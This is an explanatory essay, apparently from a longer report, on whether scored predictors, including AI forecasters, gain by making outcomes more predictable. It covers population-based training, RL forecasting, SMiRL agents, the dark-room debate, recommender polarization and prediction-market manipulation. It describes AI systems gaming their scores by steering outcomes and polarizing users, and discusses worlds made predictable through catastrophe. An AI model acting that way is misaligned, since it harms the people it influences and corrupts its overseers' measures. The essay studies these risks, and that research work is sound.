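These cases lead to forecasts that come true, but to act on the predictability incentive, the predictor must also rank the possible futures by score. Treutlein and Hudson describe a system that understands its influence perfectly and still doesn't do this. One part of the system matches the forecast to its current belief, and another updates the belief in light of the forecast. The forecast and the belief can stay matched only at a fixed point, and neither part favors fixed points with more predictable outcomes.

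### Selection between models

Developers also compare whole models and keep the ones with better scores. This comparison has no stop-gradient, so a model that made its own questions easier gets credit for the better score.

Krueger and colleagues built a small test of whether a learner will suppress variance to reduce its later loss. At each step the learner predicts two random numbers, both with mean zero, and its loss is the squared error, so predicting zero for both minimizes the expected loss at that step. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other has no variance at the next step. This deliberate error adds at least 0.25 to the current expected loss and removes the other number's whole variance from the next loss.

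Learners trained by plain gradient descent almost never acted on the incentive, so they passed the test. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best performers and slightly varies the training settings. Learners in large populations often failed, although the loss function was the same. Failures were more common with larger populations or shorter intervals.

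A second test used a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting gains half a point now and loses a full point at the next step, so an agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the agents to value only the current reward, which means they should always defect. They did so without population-based training, but with it many learned to cooperate. Cooperation counts as a failure here because it shows that an agent designed to ignore future reward was giving up current reward to get it.

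Selection had this effect even when it acted after every step. Krueger and colleagues suspect this is because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago, so it tends to be in a good position and selection favors it. To check, they ran Q-learning, a method that estimates the average reward of each action, with no selection between agents and no weight on future rewards. In three of five runs, the agent still cooperated about 80–90% of the time.

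Their third experiment simulated a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicted users' clicks. Showing someone an article raised their interest in that topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Population-based training with 20 learners made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically had only one type of user. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60%, so a weaker learner may show no sign of the problem. The researchers built the drift into the simulation and measured how much selection increased it.

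They also tried a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment so that one learner's investment benefits the next. It reduced failures in the two small tests to nearly the baseline, though with ten learners and selection at every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It didn't work well in the news simulation.

Outside the laboratory, customers choosing between forecasting firms might exert similar pressure, which would be stronger when forecasts have more influence on outcomes. Suppose one newspaper prints 80% for every concert and another prints 90%, each for its own concerts. Their expected Brier scores are −0.160 and −0.154, but single scores vary so much that each paper would need about 17,000 concerts before the difference reached two standard errors. In the bank-run example, a newspaper whose banks are at the 90%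 fixed point has an expected log score 0.348 higher than one whose banks are at 60%, and each paper would need only about 16 banks for the difference to reach two standard errors.

### From recorded data to live questions

When people act on its forecasts, a model trained on historical data may either account for the effects or ignore them. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that the data contain no cases in which the model's own forecast affected the outcome, so training gives no reason to account for such effects. But the data also contain no cases in which the forecast should have had an effect and didn't, so training gives no reason to ignore them. Both habits fit the data equally well, so the training score can't show which one the model has learned. The data do include people reasoning about how their own predictions will be received, and a model could learn to do the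 same.

Other training methods reward influence more directly. In a policy-gradient method, a standard kind of reinforcement learning, the model varies its forecasts at random, and training makes the high-scoring ones more frequent, regardless of why they scored well. If printing 90% earns more on average than printing 80%, the model will gradually shift towards 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues note that Q-learning would have the same result. Policy-gradient methods do use gradients, but they estimate the true slope shown in the table above, with no stop-gradient.

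Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models to forecast, and *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) surveys several projects that use the Brier score as a reward. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter model reads about a future event and states one probability, and its reward is exactly −(p − y)². *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a smaller model trained on about 50,000 questions. When answers are free-form, its reward is the Brier score plus one point for a correct answer, because the Brier score alone gave the model little incentive to guess on hard questions. The extra point would also make certainty more valuable to a predictor that can influence the outcome.

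These models could not influence the outcomes because the questions had already been resolved. In this respect, reinforcement learning on resolved questions is as harmless as gradient descent.

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed that safeguard in *FutureWorld*. Each evening their system gives a language model about 500 questions that should resolve the next day, such as whether Dallas's highest temperature will fall between 84 and 85°F. The model searches the web and states a probability. A day later the system looks up the outcomes, computes the rewards and updates the model. Han and colleagues report that accuracy and calibration improved over successive rounds with three models.

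In principle this is Finnveden's second case, but two features keep training from rewarding influence. First, the model can only search and answer, and the system stores its forecasts for training, so they have little chance of changing anything. Second, the system may record several forecasts for a question, but it scores them all against the same outcome. Suppose the training algorithm compares each forecast with the others on the same question, as the widely used method GRPO does. Any effect the forecasts had on the event then raises or lowers all their scores, and the comparison rewards only the forecast that came closest. Reinforcement learning can reward influence only if different forecasts lead to different outcomes, as they would if each copy of a model advised its own customers.

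Outcome training can also produce extreme forecasts for a reason unrelated to influence. According to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), models trained for long enough on resolved questions may push their forecasts towards 0% or 100%, probably without doing proper search and reasoning. Unlike a predictor that has made events more certain, such a model gives extreme forecasts for events that are as uncertain as before, so it loses accuracy on new questions. Stopping the training early can prevent this.

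### How far ahead the predictor looks

A chaotic reorganization of the parcel depot paid off only for a predictor that also optimized for later scores. A predictor that optimizes only its score on the current question can gain at most that question's entropy, and there is usually an easier way to make that one outcome predictable than simplifying everything around it.

If a predictor gives each question a weight w relative to the one before, the depot's improvement of 0.286 per question has a weighted total of 0.286 × w/(1 − w) over later questions. That total is 0.286 for w = 0.5, 2.57 for w = 0.9, and 28.3 for w = 0.99. In Krueger's prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is the better choice for any agent with a weight above one half.

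Scoring one question at a time doesn't guarantee a short horizon. Krueger's agents gave the future no weight, but selection still made some of them act as if they did. Treutlein and Hudson describe a search over training settings that keeps whichever learning algorithm scores highest over a whole series of forecasts. This search would favor algorithms that exploit their influence on outcomes, even if each forecast in the series had a stop-gradient.

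A predictor with a longer horizon might also try to change which questions people ask. *Conditioning Predictive Models* mentions a model that arranges to get easier questions. If users feed a predictor's answers back to it in a chain, it might choose its early answers to make the later questions easier.

The size of a question matters as much as the number of questions. If someone asks for a joint forecast of 1,000 independent events, each with even odds, the entropy under the log score is 1,000 × 0.693 = 693, the same as the total over 1,000 separate questions. A predictor that cares only about its current score therefore has as much at stake in that one request as a patient predictor has in the whole series.

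### The most predictable world

Taken to its extreme, the incentive favors a world in which very little is surprising. *Conditioning Predictive Models* warns that a model might steer towards highly stable worlds because it can predict them most accurately, and that such worlds are not generally good. Like Hudson, who describes the worst case as an existential risk, it notes that dead people are easier to predict than living ones. Completely controlled people would also be easy to predict.

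The comparison describes the best-scoring world, but a predictor will head towards that world only if, among other things, it chooses its forecasts or actions by their total effect on its score. Gradient descent on recorded outcomes doesn't teach this directly. *Conditioning Predictive Models* assumes only that models could plausibly maximize their accuracy and that this would be dangerous, not that they generally will.

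The questions must also be about people, and there must be many of them. A predictor of tomorrow's temperature in Dallas would gain almost nothing if everyone in Texas were gone. Even for questions about people, most of the gain comes from milder changes. If someone is at their desk at noon with probability 0.9, a rigid timetable that raises this to 0.99 adds 0.269 to the expected log score, while certainty that they will never be there again adds 0.325. The extra 0.056 per question would have to outweigh what the predictor would lose by causing a catastrophe, including during the upheaval on the way, when most forecasts would be unusually bad. A better-informed predictor may also have less to gain, as with the greenhouse doors.

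A predictor that can act only through its forecasts needs people to bring the outcome about. *Conditioning Predictive Models* considers whether people would refuse to carry out any plan whose forecast looked catastrophic. Such refusals would favor futures that look good to the people reading the forecast, and people are poor judges of complicated, distant futures. Some forecasts also come true even though nobody wants the outcome. When investors hear that a share will fall, each is better off selling, and the selling makes it fall.

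The extreme case also depends on what happens to the score when nobody is left to ask questions. Under the log and Brier scores, every uncertain question lowers the predictor's expected total, so a predictor that maximizes its total does best if people stop asking. Adding one point per question doesn't change the best report, but it reverses this incentive for yes-or-no questions under the Brier score. An honest answer then has an expected score of at least 0.75, so the same predictor gains from each further question and from having people around to ask it. If the predictor maximizes its average score instead, the number of questions alone gives it no incentive in either direction.

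## Have systems been seen making their surroundings easier to predict?

Researchers have seen artificial agents make their surroundings easier to predict, but in the clearest cases they had rewarded the agents for doing so. The evidence is weaker for systems closer to ordinary forecasting. Simulated recommender systems shift what people like, though mostly to get clicks, and governments have made their populations easier to count and tax. None of this work shows a deployed forecaster reducing the uncertainty of an outcome to improve its score.

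### Agents rewarded for an unsurprising life

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL* (surprise minimizing reinforcement learning), trained agents solely to reach familiar states. A state is what the agent observes at one moment, such as the current Tetris board. A simple statistical model, refitted after every step to the states visited so far in the episode, assigns a probability to each possible state. The agent's reward is the logarithm of the probability the model had assigned to the state that came next.

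This reward is the log score. A fixed fitting procedure produces the forecast, so the agent, unlike a forecaster, can raise its score only by acting.

Suppose the model treats each cell of the Tetris board separately and gives a 0.9 chance of being empty to a cell that has been empty in nine of the ten boards so far. The agent's reward from that cell is −0.105 when it is empty and −2.303 when it is filled, so the agent gets more reward for boards that look like earlier ones. The agent also observes the model's current parameters, so it can learn to act in ways that make later states more familiar. Berseth and colleagues note that the agent's total expected penalty (its negative reward) is never less than the total entropy of the states it visits, and equals it if the model is accurate. Any excess is the divergence term in the earlier split.

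The researchers chose environments that become disorderly on their own. In Tetris, random pieces pile up. In two scenarios based on the shooting game Doom, enemies throw fireballs. In separate tasks, a simulated humanoid robot slides towards a cliff, rides a backward-moving treadmill, or stands on a pedestal while objects hit it.

After 3,000 rounds of training, the agent played Tetris almost perfectly and never lost, matching an agent trained directly on the penalty for losing. It also learned to dodge fireballs, and the humanoid fell less often in all three tasks. Agents trained to seek novelty built increasingly varied patterns of blocks instead of clearing rows, and made the humanoid jump off the cliff.

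Berseth and colleagues also estimated how much each kind of agent changed the entropy of the states it visited, relative to a random agent. Negative numbers mean less entropy. The scales differ between games, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Game | Surprise-minimizing agent | Novelty-seeking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Doom, defending a line | −43.1 | −0.3 |
| Tetris | −11.9 | 1.5 |
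| Carnival | −23.1 | 20.4 |
| Berzerk | −2.9 | 17.2 |
| River Raid | 5.8 | −5.5 |

In the games in the first two rows, acting at random already produces about as much variety as an agent can find, and an agent has to work to reduce it. In Berzerk there is little disorder to remove. In River Raid the surprise-minimizing agent ended up with more entropy than the random one, which shows that training on a reward doesn't guarantee success. Berseth and colleagues expected their method to do poorly on most Atari games because most lack the built-in disorder of the first two.

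In one of the experiments, an agent was chased through a haunted house and could reach a safe room only through doors whose positions changed every time. Searching for the doors exposed the agent to more surprise at first and much less later, like the chaotic reorganization of the parcel depot. The agent learned to search for them only after the researchers added a bonus for visiting new places. Without the bonus, it didn't explore enough to find the room.

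In the other experiment, the researchers started the model off with a Tetris board they chose, such as a box shape or a checkerboard, as if the agent had already seen it. The agent then arranged the blocks into something similar, so the same reward led to different predictable states depending on the starting board.

### When the reward leads nowhere useful

Minimizing surprise looks intelligent in Tetris because a Tetris player also wants an orderly board. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer et al., 2024) uses two small worlds to separate minimizing surprise from doing what a player would want. In one, butterflies move at random around a map, and the surprise-minimizing agent learned to catch them because their movements were the source of variety. In the other, a static maze with a single goal, the same kind of agent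 learned to stand still, the most predictable thing to do where nothing else moves. An agent trained to maximize surprise found the goal of the maze but avoided the butterflies.

The butterfly result is a harmless illustration of Hudson's remark that the dead are easier to predict than the living. The agent was not told to catch anything, but removing the butterflies was a good way to raise its log score. As a remedy, Hugessen and colleagues propose an agent that tries both objectives and keeps whichever changes the entropy more, relative to random behavior.

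Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, proposed a single reward instead. They split the agent's uncertainty about the next state into a part that it could remove by learning how the world works and a part that it could not. The reward is the first part minus a multiple of the second. The agent therefore always has an incentive to choose actions with less random results, but this incentive dominates only in parts of the world that it already understands. Elsewhere, it explores. Such an agent would work out the rule connecting the ten switches to the lamp before taping the switches in place.

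Some engineers have used surprise minimization on purpose. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) added the surprise-minimizing SMiRL reward, with a weight of about 0.12, to the ordinary reward of a simulated energy controller. Energy use became steadier than under the ordinary reward alone. An energy supplier may well want steadier use, and the designer can adjust the weight to set how strongly the controller favors it.

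These experiments confirm one step of the argument, that a log-score reward can lead an agent to make later states more predictable if training gives it credit for its effect on them. They provide little evidence about whether a model trained to forecast would do the same. The researchers gave their agents actions, a long series of scores to add up, and no other goal, and gradient descent on recorded outcomes meets none of these conditions.

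SMiRL's reward is also stricter than a forecaster's score, because its model doesn't account for the order in which states occur. If a traffic light alternates between red and green, a forecaster who knows the pattern can predict the next color with certainty and earn a log score of 0. SMiRL's model only tracks how often each color has appeared, so it gives each a probability of about 0.5, and the agent earns about −0.693 per step. The agent would therefore gain by jamming the light on one color, although the forecaster would not.

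### Why don't animals sit in dark rooms?

Neuroscientists were debating surprise minimization before anyone built SMiRL. According to the free-energy principle, associated mainly with Karl Friston, living things act to keep the surprise of what they sense low. Surprise here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the creature's model of the world gives to a sensation, which is the log score with its sign reversed. If this drives behavior, an animal should apparently find a dark, quiet room and stay there.

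*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the objection as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. The physicist, Friston, replies that surprise depends on the creature's model as well as its sensations. A dark room has low entropy, but a creature that evolved to expect light, food and company will find it very surprising and leave. Animals adapted to caves stay because their models predict darkness.

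In scoring terms, Friston's reply is that the dark room has low entropy but a large divergence from the creature's model. Suppose that inherited model gives a 0.9 probability to encountering something that moves in any given hour. Outdoors, where that is accurate, the creature's expected log score is −0.325 an hour. In the dark room, where nothing moves, it scores ln 0.1 = −2.303, so it does better outside. A forecaster that could revise its forecast would instead give a probability of 0 in the dark room, score 0, which is the best possible log score, and have no reason to leave.

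The reply therefore works only for a creature that cannot change its forecast, like the predictor that has already stated a 30% chance for the parcel. Chris Thornton, the information theorist in the conversation, raises a related objection. If a creature is allowed any model, the theory fits whatever the creature does and becomes true by definition. If the creature has no model and relies on raw sensory data, the theory predicts that it will behave very stupidly. Friston accepts that there is a tautology and compares it to the one in natural selection.

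Sun and Firestone (2020) reopened the argument in *The Dark Room Problem*. They point out that hunger, the obvious reason to leave a dark room, is easy to predict there, so a creature that cares only about prediction error has no reason to mind it. They also ask why a thirsty creature that predicts it will drink should look for water when it could instead stop predicting that it will drink. Either change removes the error, and changing the prediction may be less work.

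Friston's supporters could answer that creatures have fixed predictions about themselves, such as "I don't linger in dark rooms". Sun and Firestone compare this to B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. That kind of explanation can account for any behavior, so it doesn't explain much. Such predictions also aren't obviously fixed, since people on hunger strike stop eating.

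Two groups replied. In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark argue that brains hold some predictions with great confidence even when the evidence is against them, such as the prediction during a famine that the body will have enough glucose. These optimistic predictions lead to action because the brain resists revising them. How firmly it holds each one can change, so a hunger striker's political commitments may temporarily outweigh the prediction of a full stomach. They also say the theory is testable, because once a researcher specifies an organism's body and initial expectations, the rest of its behavior should follow.

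In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue instead that a creature that minimizes surprise over a long future should leave the room to learn about the world, even though this means more surprise now. The term in their mathematics that rewards information gain appears only if the creature plans over sequences of actions.

Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, are not persuaded. They add an intravenous drip and a thermostat to the dark room to meet all the body's needs, and doubt that anyone would stay. They argue that predicting feasts and hikes is optimistic only for someone who wants them, so the reply brings back the desires that the theory was meant to replace. They also ask how long the long run is supposed to be, and what a terminally ill patient who finally takes a long-postponed trip is learning for later.

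Their best example is a pessimist who expects to drink too much tonight, and so may bring less cash and ask friends to keep watch. A creature that acted to make its predictions come true would instead drink more, and the friends, who now expect it too, would help. A forecaster that had already stated a 90% chance of overdrinking, and cared only about its log score, would have the same reason to drink more. People regularly forecast something bad and then try to prevent it, so their forecasts don't govern their behavior in the way that a score would.

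Optimistic predictions don't keep a scored predictor out of the dark room if it can revise its forecasts, because it then loses no score by staying there. Curiosity offers some protection, but only while the predictor expects questions about the world outside, because exploring doesn't improve its score if all the remaining questions are about the room. Furutanpey and Dustdar's design shows that a predictor that has finished learning may still gain by removing any remaining randomness.

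### Recommender systems and predictable users

Outside the laboratory, people most often suspect recommender systems, the software that chooses posts, videos or products for each user, of making their surroundings easier to predict. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes this claim in his book *Human Compatible*. Content-selection algorithms usually aim at clicks, and Russell says that the solution is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than simply to show people what they like. He also says that people with more extreme political views tend to be easier to predict. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing...*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the passage, calls the claim bold and surprising, and asks what supports it.

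In Russell's mechanism, predictability raises revenue because a platform that knows what a user will click on can show more of it. An incentive to improve a forecast score instead rewards predictability directly. Suppose a news app can show a user item A or item B and always shows the one the user is more likely to click on. A forecaster, graded by log score, states the probability of a click.

| User | Chance of clicking on A | Chance of clicking on B | Clicks per item shown | Forecaster's expected log score |
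|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.693 |
| Partisan | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.325 |
| Bored | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.056 |

The incentives to get more clicks and to forecast them accurately both favor turning the moderate into a partisan, as Russell suggests. But the forecaster would gain even more from boring the user until they stopped clicking, which is the worst result for an app that earns money from clicks. Even small changes can put the two incentives in conflict. If users click on 2% of items, raising the rate to 4% doubles the clicks but lowers the forecaster's expected log score from −0.098 to −0.168. To support the predictability explanation, a study therefore needs to show more than that recommendations change people. Ideally, it would look at cases where more clicks and better forecasts require different changes.

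Several simulations show recommenders changing their users, and nearly all of these simulations reward engagement. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) comes closest to Russell's description. A Q-learning algorithm consistently learned to polarize simulated users with its early recommendations, so that later recommendations matching their new views would succeed more reliably. The users became more predictable, but the algorithm was rewarded for engagement, and the result would be the same if predictability had no value of its own.

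Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users whose preferences change with what they see. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximize long-term engagement drove users' preferences towards a single spot. A short-sighted recommender, which considered only the next choice, did the same to a lesser degree. With random recommendations, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction. On the researchers' measure of unwanted shifts, the long-term recommender did 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which did 40% worse than a recommender penalized for shifting preferences.

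Carroll and colleagues say the incentive is to make preferences easier to satisfy. Some tastes are easier to satisfy because more content exists for them, or because people who hold them strongly engage more. Neither reason involves forecasting. A population whose tastes have converged may well be easier to predict, but in this simulation that is a side effect.

*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who respond to the platform. The platform benefits when users consume content, and their opinions drift as they consume it. Users who notice the drift can limit it by clicking less, so the platform would gain more if they were passive.

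More accurate recommendations don't necessarily narrow what each person chooses. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) compared recommendation models as simulated shoppers relied more on their suggestions. The most accurate model, NeuMF, also increased the variety of individuals' purchases the most, though the effect differed a good deal between heavy, medium and light buyers. The variety across all users' purchases first fell, then returned to about its original level. Someone who buys a wider range of things is generally harder to predict, so the NeuMF result goes against the simplest version of Russell's claim, at least for this model and these simulated shoppers.

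Of the simulations, only the news recommender of Krueger and colleagues, described earlier, was rewarded for forecasting clicks accurately rather than for engagement. But the researchers measured how far users' interests moved, not how uncertain their clicks became, so the experiment doesn't show that the extra drift made their clicks more predictable.

There is less evidence from real platforms. Carroll and colleagues cite studies in which changing the displayed content altered people's behavior, mood, beliefs and preferences. But they wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable or manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. Studies of influence also don't usually test whether users became easier to predict.

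*On the Accuracy Limits of Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) gives a way to measure how predictable a user's choices are. It calculates the entropy of the user's next choice, given the choices so far, and raises *e* to that power to get an effective number of options. A user who is equally likely to pick any of four genres has an effective number of 4. If the user starts picking one genre 70% of the time and each of the others 10%, the number falls to about 2.6, and an accurate forecaster's expected log score rises by 0.446 per choice. The measure requires no recommendation model, so it doesn't depend on how good a particular model is.

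The effective number of options measures how predictable people are, but not what made them predictable. To look for the cause, researchers could assign some users to a system rewarded for clicks, some to one rewarded for accurate forecasts, and some to Carroll's random recommender, and then compare the effective number of options over time. If the forecast reward has an effect of its own, choices should narrow more with the forecasting system than with random recommendations, even where clicks don't rise. The simulations with an engagement reward cannot test for this effect, however large the shifts they find.

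### Surnames, option prices and easy questions

Human institutions have also made the world more predictable, sometimes on a large scale. Nuño Sempere collected cases in *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)*, whose title refers to Demski's story. Many involve self-fulfilling or self-defeating forecasts, or prediction markets, which raise different problems. He lists only one, the introduction of permanent surnames, as a nudge towards predictability.

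In many societies a person's name changed with their age, their circumstances or the people they were with. Officials who wanted to collect taxes, register property or draft soldiers needed to identify each person once and unambiguously, so states pushed people to adopt fixed family names. Local people often resisted, and some villages under-reported their population to avoid taxes, forced labor or conscription. Sempere treats the state's problem as one of forecasting how much it can tax or conscript.

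Probably nothing like a forecast score drove the policy. The state gained from taxes and soldiers, and accurate records helped it get them. An abandoned village would have been perfectly predictable, but the state would not have wanted one because it would have supplied no taxes or recruits. For a predictor judged only on its score, the empty village would have been as good as a prosperous one that always paid its taxes.

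Surnames also work partly by revealing facts instead of changing them. A fixed name doesn't change how much land a farmer has, but it makes the land easier to trace to its owner. In the greenhouse example, this is closer to installing a sensor than to locking the doors. The policy did change people's lives, but much of the gain in predictability came from existing information that the state couldn't use before.

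A commenter on Sempere's collection gave the example of the Black–Scholes formula, which sets a theoretical price for financial options. According to the commenter, option prices varied widely before the formula was published and then converged on it fairly quickly. Traders who trusted the formula could profit when prices departed from it, which gave them a reason to push prices toward it. If this account is right, publishing a model made a market more regular. But the traders acted for profit, and the result didn't depend on anyone paying the formula's creators for accuracy.

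The example with a real forecasting score is more modest. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studied unusually accurate forecasters known as superforecasters, advises them to focus on questions where hard work is likely to pay off. Sempere interprets this as learning to avoid less tractable questions. One commenter objected that forecasters look for questions where they have an advantage, which may not be the easy ones. The commenter added that participants can't escape a hard question by skipping it, because they then get the superforecasters' median score for it. Another commenter suggested that a forecasting firm could build a reputation by choosing questions that look harder than they are.

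In either version, the forecaster changes which outcomes count towards the score, as in the example of the two traffic routes, but doesn't change the outcomes themselves. This is much easier than making an event more certain. It is also easier to detect, since anyone can compare the forecaster's questions with those that other forecasters answered.

Interference with the events themselves would be harder to spot, because a forecaster's scores and calibration don't reveal it. Showing it requires an estimate of how uncertain the events would have been without the forecaster, which scoring records don't normally include. The lack of a documented case is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would otherwise be. Sempere ended his collection by asking readers for more examples, particularly of prediction systems that make the world more predictable.

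## What changes when predictors are scored against one another?

Sempere's collection, *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)*, also has three examples of the opposite pressure, towards surprising outcomes, under the label "markets for entropy". In each, someone who can change an event bets on an unlikely outcome and then brings it about. One suggestion in Demski's story is to flood the streets with jelly beans. The same proper scoring rules can create either pressure, depending on the baseline, meaning the report that a predictor's score has to beat.

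### Paying for the improvement on the last estimate

A market scoring rule, a design by the economist Robin Hanson, turns any proper scoring rule into a market. The market shows a current probability, and anyone may replace it with their own. After the event, each trader receives the score of the probability they entered minus the score of the one they replaced. If the true probability is q, a trader who moves the estimate from r to p can expect

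S(p,q) − S(r,q).

The entropy of q appears in both terms, so it cancels, leaving r's divergence from the truth minus p's. An honest trader's divergence is zero, so the trader can expect to earn the full divergence of r. The expected payment therefore depends on how wrong the market was, and making the outcome more predictable does not in itself increase it.

Now suppose the trader can fix the outcome. If the market gave an outcome probability r, a trader who makes it certain earns ln(1/r) under the log score.

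| Probability the market gave the outcome | Gain from making it certain, log score | Gain, Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 2.30 | 0.81 |
| 2% | 3.91 | 0.96 |

Partial influence never scores better than making the best of these outcomes certain. As q varies, the market's divergence is the convex curve G(q) minus a straight line, so it is highest where one outcome is certain. For a yes-or-no event under a symmetric rule, that outcome is the one with the lower market probability.

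In the parcel example, suppose the market says 30%, which is accurate, and one trader knows people at the depot.

| What the trader does | Chance of arrival on Friday | Change in a lone predictor's expected log score | Trader's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Has the parcel moved up the queue | 0.5 | −0.082 | 0.087 |
| Has the parcel moved down the queue | 0.1 | +0.286 | 0.116 |
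| Has the lots drawn early | 0.3 | +0.611 | 0.611 |
| Puts the parcel in a taxi | 0.9 | +0.286 | 0.794 |

The trader does best with the taxi rather than the early draw. Even moving the parcel up the queue benefits the trader, although it makes the outcome more uncertain. The taxi also gives the trader more than 0.611, the maximum for a lone predictor.

The incentive to make outcomes predictable is the special case in which the baseline is 50% whatever anyone believes. The expected gain is then 0.693 minus the entropy of q, which is a lone predictor's expected log score for an honest report plus a constant. This applies to a trader who makes the first move in a market that opens at 50%. It also applies to the traders as a group, because the intermediate scores cancel and their total payment is the last estimate's score minus the opening one's. If they pooled their winnings, they would again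 want a predictable outcome.

An individual trader also needs secrecy, because there is nothing left to earn if the others hear about the taxi and move the market to 90% first. The name "markets for entropy" is slightly loose, since a trader earns the most from outcomes that are certain to them and surprising to everyone else.

Another way to profit is to make the market's estimate worse. Before Michigan's 2018 Senate race, an unknown outfit called Delphi Analytica published a poll, possibly invented, that put the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow. On the PredictIt market, the price of a contract on her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 and finished the day at 70. Anyone who knew the poll was false could have bought contracts at 63 cents.

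The effects of such tricks tend not to last. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) cites laboratory markets in which other traders discounted manipulators' orders, and real attempts whose effect on prices soon faded. But this evidence applies to people who move the price away from the truth. If someone changes the outcome itself, the other traders have no pricing error to correct.

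### Traders suspected of moving the outcome

*On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) modeled participants who trade on an event and then help decide it, such as a congressional staffer who can influence a key vote. In 2026, researchers and police examined two cases on Polymarket, a large online prediction market.

On Polymarket, people buy and sell contracts that pay 1 dollar if an event happens, so the price is roughly the market's probability. This isn't a scoring rule, but it rewards surprise in a similar way. If the event happens, 100 dollars spent at 2 cents a contract pays 5,000 dollars, while 100 dollars spent at 98 cents pays about 102.

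In February 2026 Polymarket launched a contract on whether the price of Bitcoin would be at least as high at the end of a five-minute window as at the start. A new window opened every five minutes, and anyone holding the contract could try to change the result by trading Bitcoin in the last seconds. Dai and colleagues found that, after the launch, net order flow on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about 50% in the final ten seconds of each window. When the contract's two sides had been nearly even, about a quarter of the late price movement reversed within ten seconds, whereas trading on real news would have left a lasting change.

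They then selected the tenth of windows, about 1,600, with the largest late bursts of trading relative to the window's usual flow. When the burst ran against a side that the market had just given a 90–100% chance, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal windows. A large burst of selling lowers a price whatever the seller's motive, so some gap would appear even without manipulation.

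Polymarket's August rule change is better evidence. It began settling the contract on an average price, which from 14 August covered the last 60 seconds, so a ten-second push counted for only a sixth as much. The late surge largely disappeared, and the remaining bursts beat the favored side no more often than in normal windows.

Dai and colleagues attribute $8.2 million of profit over two months to 821 of the roughly 243,000 wallets that traded the contract. They chose these wallets for their profits in the suspect windows, so some of the total may be luck, although the same wallets only broke even in the other windows.

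The increase in late trading was about 3.9 times as large in nearly even windows as in the rest, because a small push could decide the result there. These traders didn't simply go for the longest odds, since long shots pay more but usually cost more to bring about.

In the other case, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026), an anonymous trader bet 119 dollars that the temperature in Paris on 15 April would pass 64 degrees Fahrenheit. A sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport recorded an unusual spike, and the trader made a profit of 21,398 dollars. Those figures suggest a price of about half a cent per contract, which fits the chance of less than 1% given in Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets*. No other station in the area recorded the spike.

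The French weather service inspected the station and filed a complaint for tampering, according to a spokesperson in Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). People on online forums suggested that someone had used a hairdryer or a lighter. Police were still investigating in late April, and neither the tampering nor who was responsible had been established.

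If someone did heat the sensor, that didn't make Paris any warmer. The contract depended on one instrument, and Polymarket has since switched to a sensor at another airport. A forecaster graded by log score on that instrument's readings would have had a reason to keep them steady, while the holder of a half-cent contract had a reason to make them jump.

### Predictors that know the same things

A trader who fixes an outcome profits because the market doesn't know about it. Hudson proposes a baseline that leaves no such gap. Several predictors with the same information report at the same time, and each receives its own score minus the average score of the others:

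score of predictor i = s(pᵢ,q) − average of s(pⱼ,q) over every other predictor j.

Here s is any symmetric, strictly proper rule. The scores always add up to zero. (Hudson also allows an extra term that depends only on the other predictors' reports.)

Suppose two predictors forecast the delayed parcel, and one of them gets it moved down the queue. Both know this and forecast 10%, so their expected log scores both rise from −0.611 to −0.325. The difference between their scores is still 0, so making the outcome more predictable gives neither an advantage over the other.

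The same subtraction removes the reason to exaggerate in the concert example, where a predictor scored alone did best by stating 90%. Suppose the newspaper prints the average of two forecasts. If one predictor states 80% and the other 90%, the newspaper prints 85% and the true chance of a sellout is 81%. Under the Brier score, the divergence is 0.0001 for the first predictor and 0.0081 for the second. The second predictor's expected score after the subtraction is therefore −0.008, but it would have been 0 if that predictor had also stated 80%.

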